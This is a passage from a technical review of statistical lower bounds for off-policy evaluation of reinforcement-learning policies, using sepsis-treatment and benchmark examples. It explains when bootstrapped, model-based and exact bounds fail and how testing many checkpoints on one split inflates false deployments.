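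On Mountain Car, the model-based and WDR bounds got close to the true value with less data than any version of importance sampling needed, except on very small datasets, where per-decision weighted importance sampling did better. The model does worse there because it assumes the car stays where it is when data is missing. A car that stays put never reaches the goal, so the model underestimates the policy until the data fills those gaps. Both new methods had error rates well below 5% without looser bounds, because their low-variance estimates keep the bound close to the true value. With only two trajectories, any of the methods could be wrong more than 5% of the time.

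In CliffWorld, the model-based bound with the wrong regression quickly settled at a value that was too low, and more data did not raise it. This error made the bound too cautious, but Hanna and colleagues warn that a wrong model can just as well be too optimistic, which would make the method unsafe. WDR with the same wrong model recovered given enough data, but with smaller datasets its bound was worse than that of per-decision weighted importance sampling, which uses no model. The error rates on this task are rough because, with 100 datasets, chance alone could make a true rate of 5% look like 1% or 9%.

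Can a team calculate how biased its model might be and subtract that from the bound? Hanna and colleagues prove that

|v̂ − v(π)| ≤ 2√2 × L × r_max × √D,

where L is the number of decisions and r_max is the largest reward at one decision, so that L × r_max is the most a policy could earn. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real trajectories that the target policy would produce and those it produces in the model. It is zero if the model generates every trajectory with the right probability. Because the data come from the behaviour policy, the formula for D is an importance-weighted average:

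D = E[w × log(p(H)/p̂(H))],

where p(H) and p̂(H) are the probabilities of trajectory H under the target policy in reality and in the model.

The bound is too loose to subtract, as they acknowledge. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time have a divergence of about 0.02. If the largest possible return is 1, the formula allows a bias of 0.4, although mistaking one coin for the other could change the expected return by at most 0.1. The theorem is more useful as a guide to checking the model. A team can measure how badly the model predicts records it was not fitted to, and give more weight to the records that the new policy would be likely to produce. The weighting matters because a model may predict the results of typical care very well but those of the new policy's preferred treatments poorly.

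### When the policy is still learning

The target policies in those experiments were fixed in advance. In practice a team wants to test a policy repeatedly as training changes it, and the policy may drift far from the behaviour policy. Radi and colleagues studied this setting on Mountain Car, and Radi's thesis adds a second task.

The logged data came from a half-trained policy that also took a random action 30% of the time. Each run had ten iterations of 300 new trajectories, with 20 for training and 280 for testing. The experiment compared three learning methods. Behaviour cloning imitates the logged actions, batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) looks for better actions among those reasonably common in the data, and Double DQN looks for the best action without that restriction. After each round of training, separate 95% lower bounds were computed with weighted importance sampling, a learned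 model and WDR. The whole experiment was repeated 40 times, and each policy was run in the simulator for 1,000 episodes to find its true value.

BCQ and Double DQN learned policies better than the behaviour policy, which cloning could at best match. Weighted importance sampling never detected an improvement. With Double DQN, the model-based and WDR bounds exceeded the behaviour policy's value at the fourth iteration.

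The second task was Pendulum, where a motor must swing a pendulum upright and keep it there by applying any amount of force within a range. Radi used 400 test trajectories per iteration and replaced Double DQN with BEAR, a method that explicitly keeps the new policy close to the data. Soft actor-critic, which like Double DQN lacks this restriction, never learned a policy better than the behaviour policy. The table gives the average distance between the lower bound and the true value over all iterations and runs.

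| Task and learning method | Weighted importance sampling | Learned model | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, cloning | 28.7 | 22.7 | 17.6 |
| Mountain Car, BCQ | 43.7 | 13.6 | 12.8 |
| Mountain Car, Double DQN | 49.0 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Pendulum, cloning | 268.5 | 33.5 | 161.1 |
| Pendulum, BCQ | 602.5 | 25.0 | 307.1 |
| Pendulum, BEAR | 432.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |

Radi calls these distances errors, but they mostly measure how loose the bounds are, since a lower bound is supposed to lie below the true value. A distance of 49 is still huge on Mountain Car, where Radi's plots of policy values run from −100 to −10, and anyone using a bound that loose would reject almost any policy.

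According to Radi, weighted importance sampling becomes less accurate when the new policy differs more from the behaviour policy. On both tasks, the cloned policy stayed closest to the data, and importance sampling had its smallest error for that policy. The error for Double DQN may be partly because it normally produces a deterministic policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A trajectory then gets a weight of zero if the behaviour policy takes any other action, and few of the 280 test trajectories would contribute to the estimate.

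The Pendulum results show that WDR depends on weights too. Its error was more than five times as large with BCQ as with BEAR, while the model's error hardly changed. The model did well on every Pendulum policy, but both tasks follow simple physics that a program can learn from a few hundred trajectories. In Radi's own study of sepsis records, a model of the patient's condition failed to detect that the policy was improving.

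The experiments are good evidence about which bounds are tight enough to be useful, but 40 runs are too few to establish whether the tighter bounds are wrong more often. Radi reports error rates of about 5% on Mountain Car, with two slightly higher results that Radi expects more data to correct. A method with a true error rate of 5% would average two errors in 40 runs, but a method with a 10% rate would still have a 22% chance of making two or fewer. The 5% method would also make four or more errors about 14% of the time. Distinguishing the two rates reliably would take nearly 200 runs.

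### When the bootstrap works for models and FQE

Bootstrapping an average is well understood, and ordinary importance sampling is an average. A learned model or FQE turns the data into an estimate in a much more complicated way, so Kostrikov and Nachum require good coverage as well as enough data. Their proof defines good coverage as every combination of situation and action that the target policy can reach having a probability in the data above some fixed ε > 0. It also assumes bounded rewards.

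The bootstrap needs the coverage condition because it relies on small changes in the data causing small changes in the estimate. Suppose only one patient in the test split got low fluids and a vasopressor, and this patient survived. The estimated survival rate for that course is 1. About 37% of resamples leave this patient out, and the program has to use a default value. If the default is 0, the policy's estimated value falls by 0.12. In a problem with a limited number of situations, more data eventually remove such jumps. With continuous measurements such as blood pressure, some situations always have almost no data, and Kostrikov and Nachum conclude that the condition almost never holds.

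The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, however, that evaluating a policy only requires data about the situations that policy leads to, while finding the best policy requires data about the situations the best one leads to.

To reduce the jumps, Kostrikov and Nachum blend the default into every estimate, so that it fades gradually as data accumulate. If d is the share of the data with a given situation and action, r̄ is its average reward there, and κ is a small positive constant, the blended reward is

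(d × r̄ + κ × default) / (d + κ).

They blend the predicted next situations in the same way. The bootstrap is then valid regardless of what the data cover, but the estimate being bootstrapped is slightly biased. With neural networks, they get a similar effect from weight decay, which penalises large parameters during training.

They also address the problem that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when data are scarce. They propose adding two copies of every record, one with a slightly higher reward and one with a slightly lower one. Shifting rewards by a quarter of their standard deviation raises the overall variance by only about 4%. Resampling alone would show no variation where the few recorded rewards happened to be identical, but the shifted copies add some.

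In tests on 200 datasets from Frozen Lake, a small grid with slippery moves, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have when there were fewer than 50 episodes. With the noisy rewards, coverage was close to the stated level and usually slightly above it. In tests on three simulated robots, weight decay was essential because without it some FQE intervals lay entirely outside the plotted range. Even with such safeguards, some intervals for HalfCheetah missed the true value. FQE did better overall than the learned model, and both beat importance sampling. However, the robot results come from only five repetitions each, which is too few to establish an error rate.

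Kostrikov and Nachum found that naive ensembles gave poor intervals in their initial experiments. This method skips resampling, trains several networks on the same full dataset, and treats their disagreement as the uncertainty. The networks differ only in their random starting points and the randomness of training, so they may agree closely about the 300 patients they all saw, even though another 300 patients would have led all of them to a different answer. The bootstrap is meant to measure how much the answer varies from one sample of patients to another.

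For FQE with linear functions, Hao and colleagues proved that, under policy completeness and sufficient coverage, the distribution of bootstrapped errors approaches the true one, and that no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than FQE in large samples. On Cliff Walking, their intervals were much narrower than those based on importance sampling and an exact inequality, and almost as narrow as intervals computed from the true distribution. With ten episodes the intervals were too narrow, and Hao and colleagues recommend using the method only with more than 50. They also applied the method with neural networks, which their proofs don't cover, to a sepsis simulator. There they plotted estimated confidence regions for two policies at once instead of counting errors.

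Newer results suggest that whether 50 episodes are enough depends on how different the two policies are. Wang and colleagues tested their method, which generates new trajectories from a fitted model, on Cliff Walking with different behaviour and target policies. With 50 trajectories, their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 72 of 100 trials, compared with 93 for resampling whole episodes. With 200 trajectories the figures were 88 and 94, and with 500 they were 95 and 93. These intervals are two-sided, so some of the misses would not have produced a lower bound that was too high.

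The intervals from whole episodes were also of little use with 50 trajectories, because their average width was 944 on a task where the penalty for falling off the cliff is 50. On a simpler task with two situations and 100 trajectories, the new method gave intervals about 11% narrower than resampling episodes, with similar coverage. It therefore makes better use of limited data when the policies are fairly similar, but is riskier when they aren't.

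Other recent work goes beyond the plain bootstrap. *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways of computing confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Luo and co-authors (2026) that gives intervals valid for every starting situation simultaneously. A hospital could use it to see whether a policy is good for the sickest patients as well as on average. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that some intervals for a policy's value have guarantees that hold with a limited sample under mild conditions.

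### Choosing an estimator

Hanna and colleagues recommend an exact inequality with importance sampling if safety must be strictly guaranteed and there is enough data. Otherwise the choice depends mainly on the model. If it predicts new records well, even after weighting them towards the new policy's choices, the model-based bootstrap needs the least data. If nobody knows how good the model is, they prefer WDR. If the model is clearly poor, they regard ordinary or per-decision importance sampling as the safest approximate method, provided that the team first rescales returns or rewards to between 0 and 1. Most weights are close to zero, and after this rescaling they pull the estimate down, which makes the lower bound conservative.

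Radi and colleagues instead recommend model-based or doubly robust methods in general, because importance sampling missed every improvement in their experiments. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because importance sampling erred by being too cautious, which makes a team miss a better policy but doesn't lead it to deploy a bad one. The tasks were also easy to model, so a team should check its own model before following the newer advice.

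Hospital data make the choice harder. The doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment are unknown, which Hanna and colleagues consider a reason to use a model, perhaps the only option. A deterministic dosing policy is another reason, since most patients' importance weights would be zero. But a patient's condition is much harder to predict than the position of a car. FQE is attractive here because it needs neither predictions of every measurement nor the doctors' probabilities, though it still has to learn the returns accurately for treatments that doctors seldom gave.

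With few trajectories, WDR pulls the estimate towards the behaviour policy's value. Hanna and colleagues consider this harmless if the behaviour policy is also the baseline, because a worse policy's estimate should still fall below the baseline on average. That argument fails if the baseline is lower than the behaviour policy's value. Suppose a hospital requires a survival rate of 0.65, its doctors achieve 0.69 and a new policy would achieve 0.60. The pull towards 0.69 could raise the lower bound above 0.65, and the hospital would then deploy a policy that does not meet its requirement.

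## When is a single bootstrapped bound wrong?

Even if a team tests only one policy, once, on an untouched split, a 95% bootstrapped bound can exceed the policy's true value far more than 5% of the time. Resampling draws only from the recorded trajectories, so it can't account for outcomes missing from them or for errors that affect every resample in the same way. Some of these problems make the bound too high, which can cause a false deployment. Others make it loose, meaning lower than it needs to be, so the team may keep its current system instead of deploying a better one.

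### Rare failures

Suppose a policy fails in 1% of episodes. The return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the policy value is 0.99. For simplicity, assume the policy itself produced the 50 test episodes, so every importance weight is 1. The probability that all 50 are successes is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. In that case, every resample contains only successes, so every estimate is 1 and the lower bound is 1, which is above the true value of 0.99.

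With even one failure in the split, the percentile bound is at most 0.94, which is below the true value. The error rate is therefore 60.5%, about twelve times what the team asked for. If the current system fails in 0.5% of episodes, the team has a 60.5% chance of replacing it with one that fails twice as often. The bound can be much further from the true value when failures have very low returns. If a failure gives a return of −199 instead of 0, the policy value is −1, but the team still has a 60.5% chance of computing a lower bound of 1.

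Other approximate methods also fail when all the returns are the same. The t-test's standard deviation is 0, so it also gives a bound of 1, and BCa's formula for skew divides zero by zero. Kostrikov and Nachum point out the extreme case of a single record, where the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point. Their remedy is to add noise to the rewards, scaled to the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. If each episode has only one reward and all the returns are the same, that standard deviation is 0, so the remedy adds no noise.

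The exact binomial bound handles this case correctly. It is the success rate p at which 50 successes in a row would have a 5% probability. Solving p⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 94.2%. To show that the policy succeeds more than 98% of the time, the team would need 149 episodes without a failure. This method works only if every return has one of two values and the team doesn't have to reweight the returns.

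### When a few trajectories carry most of the weight

Importance weighting can leave a large test split with very little information. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is n. Suppose instead that a split has 100 trajectories, one with a weight of 90 and the others with weights of 0.1. That one trajectory has 90% of the total weight, and n_eff = 99.9² / (90² + 99 × 0.1²) = 1.23. The weighted estimate then depends almost entirely on one patient's outcome.

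Long stays make this problem hard to avoid. In the earlier example with 17 decisions, doctors chose between two treatments with equal probability, while the new policy chose one of them 75% of the time. The average squared weight is 1.25¹⁷, or about 44, so 300 patients give an effective sample size of only about seven.

The formula can also give false reassurance, because it uses only the weights in the split. Under the new policy, about 16% of patients would get the preferred treatment at least 15 times out of 17. Only about one in 850 of the doctors' patients got it that often, so a split of 300 has a 70% chance of containing no such patients, in which case it would have no record of any harm from that much treatment.

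Whether this makes the bound too high depends on the estimator. With ordinary importance sampling and returns between 0 and 1, missing patients can only lower the estimate, so the bound is usually loose. Weighted importance sampling averages over the patients who are present, so its estimate is too high if the missing ones would have done worse. Negative returns can also make the bound too high with ordinary importance sampling, because the missing patients would have lowered the estimate. In preliminary experiments, Hanna and colleagues found that bootstrapped importance sampling gave overconfident bounds when they didn't rescale the returns.

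*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) shows the effect even with one decision per case. Its benchmark compares 95% percentile bootstrap intervals with known true values, using 2,160 intervals per estimator. For importance weighting, coverage was close to 95% where the weights were well behaved, but fell to 89% in a setting that the benchmark's check for fragile weights had flagged. A team can run such a check before relying on a bound.

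### Actions the behaviour policy never took

No statistical method can make up for actions that never appear in the data. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), a paper about choosing one policy from many, proves this with a single-decision problem. The behaviour policy always takes action A and gets a reward of 0, while the target policy always takes action B. B's reward is −1 in one environment and +1 in another.

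Both environments produce identical logs, in which every action is A and every reward is 0, so any method that uses only the log gives the same lower bound in both. The target policy's return is always −1 in one environment and always +1 in the other, so a bound that is valid in both can't be above −1. The team already knew that −1 was the lowest possible reward, so the bound adds no information. More records of A wouldn't change this. If rewards have no known minimum, no finite bound is valid. Shihab and colleagues state their result for quantiles of the return, but it also applies to the policy value here because every return under the target policy is the same within each environment.

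The estimator fills the gap with an assumption. Ordinary importance sampling gives every trajectory in this log a weight of 0, so the estimate and the bound are both 0, which is too high if B's true reward is −1. If the team first rescales rewards from the range −1 to +1 to the range 0 to 1, an estimate of 0 corresponds to the worst possible reward, so the bound is valid but useless. A learned model uses its default value for B, and an optimistic default makes the bound too high.

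When the data lack some of the treatments a new policy would give, they can only narrow the policy's value to a range. In the sepsis example, the new policy gives 12% of patients low fluids and a vasopressor. If no doctor had ever done so, the policy's survival rate could be anywhere from 0.70, if all of those patients die, to 0.82, if they all survive. More records of the doctors' usual treatments would not narrow this range. The team would need evidence about the missing treatment, from a trial for example, or would have to assume the survival rate is 0.70.

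### Errors that every resample shares

A model of the wrong form gives a biased estimate on every resample. The vasopressor-only model from the previous section underestimated the new policy's value, which made the bound loose, but the same model can overestimate a different policy. For example, a policy that always gives low fluids and adds a vasopressor 35% of the time has a true survival rate of 0.67, worse than the doctors' 0.69. The model predicts 0.72 because it leaves out the harm from low fluids.

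This policy has about a 24% chance of passing the 95% test with 200 test patients and about a 91% chance with 2,000. More data makes false deployment more likely because the bound gets closer to the wrong value of 0.72.

Reusing one fitted model for every resample makes intervals too narrow even if the model has the right form. The allocation benchmark did this with its outcome model, and the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 89% of the time. A lower bound computed this way tends to be too close to the estimate, so it exceeds the true value too often.

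Importance weighting has a similar problem when the doctors' treatment probabilities are estimated. In the sepsis example, doctors start a vasopressor with probability 0.2. If the team uses data from another ward and estimates this probability as 0.15, patients who received the drug get weights a third too large, and the estimated survival rate converges to 0.96 instead of 0.80. With an estimate of 0.25, it would converge to 0.71, and the lower bound would be loose. Resampling the test patients does not reveal either error.

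Model-based methods are less sensitive to errors in the estimated behaviour policy. Wang and colleagues use that policy only to generate new datasets that resemble the original one. An error in it changes how often each treatment appears in the generated data, and therefore how much the estimates vary, but it doesn't change the original estimate.

### Related patients and a changing world

Resampling whole stays accounts for correlation between decisions within a stay, but different stays can also be correlated. Patients may share a ward, a doctor or an outbreak of infection, and the same person may be admitted several times. If a split has equal groups of m stays, and the returns of any two stays in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average return is 1 + (m−1)ρ times what it would be for independent stays.

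With 20 patients from each of 20 wards and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 2.9. A bootstrap that resamples patients individually greatly underestimates the spread, and a nominal 5% error rate becomes about 17%. The team can avoid this by resampling whole wards, although it then has only 20 units to resample.

Exact methods have the same weakness. Shihab and colleagues tested simultaneous 95% lower bounds on the low quantiles of several policies' scores. With independent trajectories, the bounds all held simultaneously 95.7% of the time. When they treated consecutive pieces of data as independent, this fell to 91.8% with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring pieces, and to 83.9% with a correlation of 0.6. They also warn that replacing n with an estimated effective sample size isn't enough to repair an exact formula.

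Collecting data from more patients doesn't protect a bound against changes in the world either, such as the resistant bacteria mentioned earlier. If survival falls by three percentage points after the hospital collects its records, the bound is three points too high. If general care improves, the bound still holds but is lower than it needs to be. Thomas and colleagues note that companies commonly retrain advertising policies every day because their customers' behaviour changes, but hospitals can't replace their data that quickly.

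### The baseline has an error too

When the baseline is an estimate, its error adds to the risk of a false deployment. Suppose the new policy is exactly as good as the doctors, and the team estimates the doctors' value from separate patients, about as precisely as the new policy's. The difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation about √2 times that of either one, but L accounts only for the error in the new policy's estimate. The new policy would therefore pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

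One alternative is to compute an interval for each policy and deploy the new policy only if the intervals don't overlap. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes this method for cases where the current policy's value is unknown. The method is safe but too strict. In the same example, requiring the new policy's 95% lower bound to exceed the doctors' 95% upper bound would reduce the error rate to about 1%, but the team would miss more real improvements.

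Comparing L with a lower bound on the baseline's value would be a mistake, because the baseline's true value may be well above its lower bound. Shihab and colleagues likewise note, for quantiles, that beating the baseline's certified lower bound doesn't show that the new policy is better.

When the same test split supplies both estimates, the team can bootstrap the difference between them:

1. Draw a resample of n trajectories.
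2. Estimate the new policy's value from it, and subtract the average recorded return in the same resample.
3. Repeat this B times and sort the differences.
4. Deploy if the 5th percentile of the differences is above 0.

With ordinary importance sampling, each patient contributes wG − G, or (w−1)G, so the team again only has to average n numbers. Using these differences accounts for the error in both estimates and for their tendency to rise and fall together. A split that happens to contain many survivors raises both estimates, and part of that effect cancels out in the difference.

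In the sepsis example, bootstrapping the difference reduces the number of patients needed for a 50% chance of passing from 390 to about 325. The reduction is larger when the new policy is closer to the doctors' habits, because more of the weights are near 1. The difference is also unaffected by some changes in the world, such as a new infection that lowers survival equally under both policies.

*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applies an exact method, instead of the bootstrap, to the same difference. In its "gated deployment", a team deploys the new policy once the data rule out all negative differences and discards it once they rule out all positive ones. If the baseline comes from other patients, the team can still bootstrap each group separately and subtract, but it loses the cancellation.

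### Recent tests of bootstrap intervals

Two studies from 2026 compare bootstraps on toy problems and seem to disagree. In *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2026) used RiverSwim, a problem with six positions along a river, a small reward at one end and a large one at the other. Like Wang and colleagues, they generated new data from a fitted model. They simulated 1,000 datasets per setting and used 50-step episodes to evaluate fixed policies. When a dataset had at least 500 steps (ten episodes), their 95% percentile intervals contained the true value about 92–97% of the time. Intervals from resampling whole episodes contained it too rarely.

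On Cliff Walking, by contrast, Wang and colleagues found that the model-based intervals missed too often when the behaviour and target policies differed. The results may differ partly because of the shape of the data. Ten long episodes give the ordinary bootstrap only ten units to resample, but 500 steps provide a lot of information about six positions and two actions. Su and colleagues found that coverage was worst for positions and actions that the behaviour policy rarely visited, and sparse data of this kind may explain the poor results on Cliff Walking. The type of interval may also matter, since Wang and colleagues used the reversed percentile method, while Su and colleagues got better results with the ordinary percentile method.

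With small samples, bootstrapped intervals missed the true value too often even when the target policy had collected the data. Wang and colleagues resampled ten such episodes of Cliff Walking, and their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88 of 100 trials. When they resampled individual transitions instead, the intervals always contained it but were almost six times as wide. Treating transitions as independent can therefore make a bound very loose, though in other cases it can make the bound too high.

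These intervals are all two-sided, but the results suggest that a bootstrap's reliability depends on both the total number of trajectories and how much data the team has about the situations the new policy would reach.

### Exact bounds and what they cost

Several exact bounds improve on Hoeffding's inequality. Bernstein's inequality is tighter when the variance is small, but it requires the true variance. Empirical Bernstein inequalities instead use a variance estimated from the data, with a correction for estimating it. The capped inequality of Thomas and colleagues is one of these. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses a similar bound to decide when a new policy is safe to deploy.

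*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) instead derives a lower bound from the winnings of an imaginary gambler. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each test episode at odds that would be fair if the policy value were m. If the true value is m or lower, the gambler can't expect to make money by betting on high returns, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team therefore rejects any m at which the gambler reaches 20 units, and the lower bound is the smallest m it can't reject.

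In the rare-failure example, suppose the gambler bets half their money on success each time. At m = 0.89, the fair payout for a success is 0.5 × 0.11/0.89, or about 6.2% of the gambler's money. After 50 successes in a row, 1 unit has grown to about 20, so the lower bound is 0.89. Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein formula give lower bounds of about 0.82 or 0.83 from the same data.

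*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) proves that betting intervals are narrower than existing empirical Bernstein intervals when samples are large, and that no exact method can do much better than betting. *STaR-Bets* (2025) proposes a new betting scheme to tighten the intervals further. Betting can also produce bounds that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so a team can add patients after an inconclusive result without invalidating the guarantee. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) computes such bounds from doubly robust estimates, with extreme values cut off.

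The usual objection to exact bounds is that they are too loose. *Tighter Confidence Intervals for Rating Systems* (2019) points out that with small samples, the correction term in the empirical Bernstein bound can be so large that the bound is uninformative. On Frozen Lake, Kostrikov and Nachum found that earlier methods, including importance sampling with Hoeffding's or the empirical Bernstein inequality, mostly had coverage far below or far above the stated level.

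The table shows roughly how many sepsis patients each method needs for a 50% chance of showing that the new policy beats a known baseline of 0.69, using ordinary importance sampling.

| Method | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| t-test or bootstrap | 390 |
| Betting, with the best fixed stake | 740 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1,730 |
| Hoeffding | 2,850 |

The betting figure somewhat understates the number of patients needed, because the best stake depends on the true distribution of returns, and practical methods have to learn that stake from the data. Even so, with betting, an exact guarantee takes about twice as many patients, down from more than four times as many in 2015.

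Whether to accept a looser bound in return for an exact guarantee depends on the data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an exact guarantee, for its main results and the bootstrap only for additional ones. An exact bound makes sense when rare disasters are possible, because a bootstrapped bound may be tight only because the test split contains none. With a few thousand patients and moderate weights, the bootstrap is a reasonable choice, and an exact bound may reject a policy that is clearly better. Neither kind of bound corrects for a biased model, wrong action probabilities or unrecognised links between patients, so a team has to check for those separately.

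## How does testing many checkpoints on one split raise the rate of false deployments?

A training run produces a series of policies, and a team with a working bound will naturally compute it for every checkpoint to see when the policy becomes good enough. Each bound may be wrong only 5% of the time on its own, but the team deploys if any checkpoint passes, so every extra test adds another chance of deploying a bad policy.

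### Thirty tests on the same patients

Radi's study of sepsis treatment shows how a careful researcher ends up testing many checkpoints on one split. The study used the records of 19,418 intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III database, of whom just over 9% died. Radi trained on 70% of the patients and tested on the other 30%, keeping the share of deaths the same in both parts, so the test split held about 5,800 patients and a little over 500 deaths. The only reward came at the end of a stay, +1 for survival and −1 for death, so the doctors' average return was about 0.82 without discounting.

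The learning method was BCQ, which avoids actions that are rare in the data. It ran for 300,000 updates, and Radi computed 95% bootstrapped lower bounds after every 10,000, so 30 checkpoints were tested at δ = 0.05 on the same patients. Radi acknowledges that this creates a multiple testing problem and explains that the test set was too small to divide. Each of 30 separate splits would have had about 194 patients and 17 deaths.

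The results, averaged over ten training runs, did not clearly support deployment. With weighted importance sampling, the estimate rose above the doctors' value during training, but the lower bound never did. The learned model's estimate did not show the improvement. WDR's lower bound roughly reached the doctors' value and then fell, and some of its estimates were outside the possible range of −1 to +1, so Radi clipped them. A single run's bound may have exceeded the doctors' value even where the average did not.

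So the study didn't recommend a bad policy, but with this design it could have. Radi's general procedure alternates training and testing until a lower bound exceeds the baseline, then returns the policy. *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024), the later journal version of this work, also demonstrates the approach on medical data.

### The probability of at least one false pass

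Suppose all 30 checkpoints have a true value equal to the baseline, so deploying any of them is a false deployment. The family-wise error rate is the probability that at least one passes the test.

The simplest limit on this probability is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is 30 × 0.05 = 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so the union bound gives no protection in this case.

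If the tests were independent, the chance that none of them passed would be 0.95³⁰ = 0.215, and the family-wise error rate would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%.

Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) do the same calculation for 100 tests in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* and get 99.4%. The rate also depends on how accurate each bound is. If a bootstrapped bound is wrong 8% of the time instead of 5%, 30 independent tests give at least one false pass 92% of the time.

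But tests of checkpoints from one run on one split are not independent. A split with unusually many survivors makes every checkpoint look good, and neighbouring checkpoints recommend similar doses. To include this, write the error in checkpoint k's estimate, measured in standard errors, as

Zₖ = √ρ × C + √(1−ρ) × Uₖ.

C is the luck that all the checkpoints share and Uₖ is the luck of checkpoint k alone. All of these are independent standard normal variables, so any two checkpoints' errors have correlation ρ. A checkpoint passes if Zₖ is above 1.645. For a given value c of the shared luck, the tests are independent, and averaging over c gives

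family-wise error rate = 1 − ∫ φ(c) × Φ((1.645 − √ρ × c) / √(1−ρ))³⁰ dc,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. With ρ = 0.9 the answer is 14.9%, about three times the intended rate.

| Correlation between checkpoints | At least one false pass | Same rate as this many independent tests | How much the best estimate overstates, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
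| 0 | 78.5% | 30 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 39.7% | 10 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 14.9% | 3.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 7.4% | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 0 |

Correlation changes how false passes are spread across series, but their average number is 1.5 in every row. When the tests are independent, a series with any false passes has about two on average. When the correlation is 0.9, far fewer series have any, but those that do have about ten each. A team that sees ten checkpoints pass may take this as ten confirmations, even though the same lucky patients could have produced all of them.

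Testing more checkpoints on the same split raises the rate of false deployments, but slowly if the checkpoints are similar. With 300 checkpoints and a correlation of 0.9, the rate is about 22%. If the tests were independent, a false pass would be almost certain.

### How alike are checkpoints?

The correlation of 0.9 is only an assumption, and the rate depends heavily on it. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled pictures. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. They also trained 320 models with randomly chosen settings on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller pictures, and saved ten checkpoints of each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy were also much more alike than they would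 have been if their mistakes were independent.

But high agreement doesn't necessarily mean high correlation. For two ImageNet models with the average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement on 85% of images corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. Mania and colleagues found 97.5% agreement in an automated search for network designs, but those models were about 97% accurate and would have agreed on 94% of images by chance, so the correlation is also about 0.6. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance of a false pass in 30 tests is roughly one in three.

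Checkpoints of a treatment policy could be more or less alike than this. BCQ keeps the policy near the doctors' habits, and Radi found that its distance from them slowly shrank during training, which should make the later checkpoints similar. But importance weights can make the checkpoints' estimates less alike, because small differences multiply across a patient's decisions. If one checkpoint gives each recorded action a probability 10% higher than another does, a patient with 17 decisions gets a weight five times as large. The estimates for two policies that look almost the same to a doctor may therefore depend mostly on different patients.

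A team can measure the correlation between checkpoints' estimated values by using the same 2,000 resamples for every checkpoint. The correlation will usually be lower between checkpoints far apart in training. If neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.9 and all other pairs have a lower one, the family-wise error rate is higher than 14.9%.

The chance of a false pass also depends on the baseline. Bootstrapping the difference between a checkpoint and the doctors removes the luck that both estimates share, which is often a large part of why the checkpoints' estimates are correlated. Suppose 80% of the variance in each checkpoint's estimate comes from luck shared with the doctors' estimate, 10% from luck shared only among the checkpoints, and 10% from luck of its own. The estimates have a correlation of 0.9, but the differences have a correlation of only 0.5. Thirty tests of the differences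 would then have a 40% chance of at least one false pass, compared with 15% for tests against a known baseline. The difference is still a better test of a single policy because it is more precise, but a team that uses differences can't rely on the checkpoints' similarity to keep the error rate down.

### Checkpoints above and below the baseline

Thirty checkpoints exactly at the baseline are the worst case for this calculation. A checkpoint that is truly better than the baseline can't cause a false deployment. If only ten of the 30 are no better than the baseline and the tests are independent, the rate of false deployments falls from 78.5% to 40%. With five, it falls to 23%.

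Checkpoints well below the baseline seldom pass either. The next table assumes that all 30 lie the same distance below it.

| True value below the baseline | Rate if independent | Rate at a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.5% | 14.9% |
| 1 standard error | 11.6% | 1.9% |
| 2 standard errors | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Early checkpoints are usually poor and add little risk. Suppose the first ten are two standard errors below the baseline, the next ten are one below, and the last ten are level with it. If the tests are independent, the total rate of false deployment is 43%, and the last ten alone would give 40%. The risk is greatest when training levels off near the current system's performance, because the team then keeps testing policies that are almost good enough.

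*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model repeatedly proposed changes to a program that classifies land by its forest cover. Each of the 30 runs had 200 rounds of up to eight proposals, all judged on the same evaluation set. One procedure accepted a change only if it passed a test at the 5% level, which allowed up to 48,000 tests across the runs. If every proposal had been exactly as good as the current program and every test had a true error rate of 5%, about 2,400 of those 48,000 tests would have passed by chance. But with 2,000 evaluation examples, the procedure accepted only four changes that brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

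Most proposals were presumably clearly worse than the current program. Others may have been so similar to it that there was little evidence for the test to use, since it counts only examples where the two programs differ. The 78.5% figure therefore doesn't predict the rate for a real series of checkpoints. But a team can't count on a lower rate, because it is still trying to find out how far each checkpoint truly is from the baseline.

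### Is repeated testing harmless in practice?

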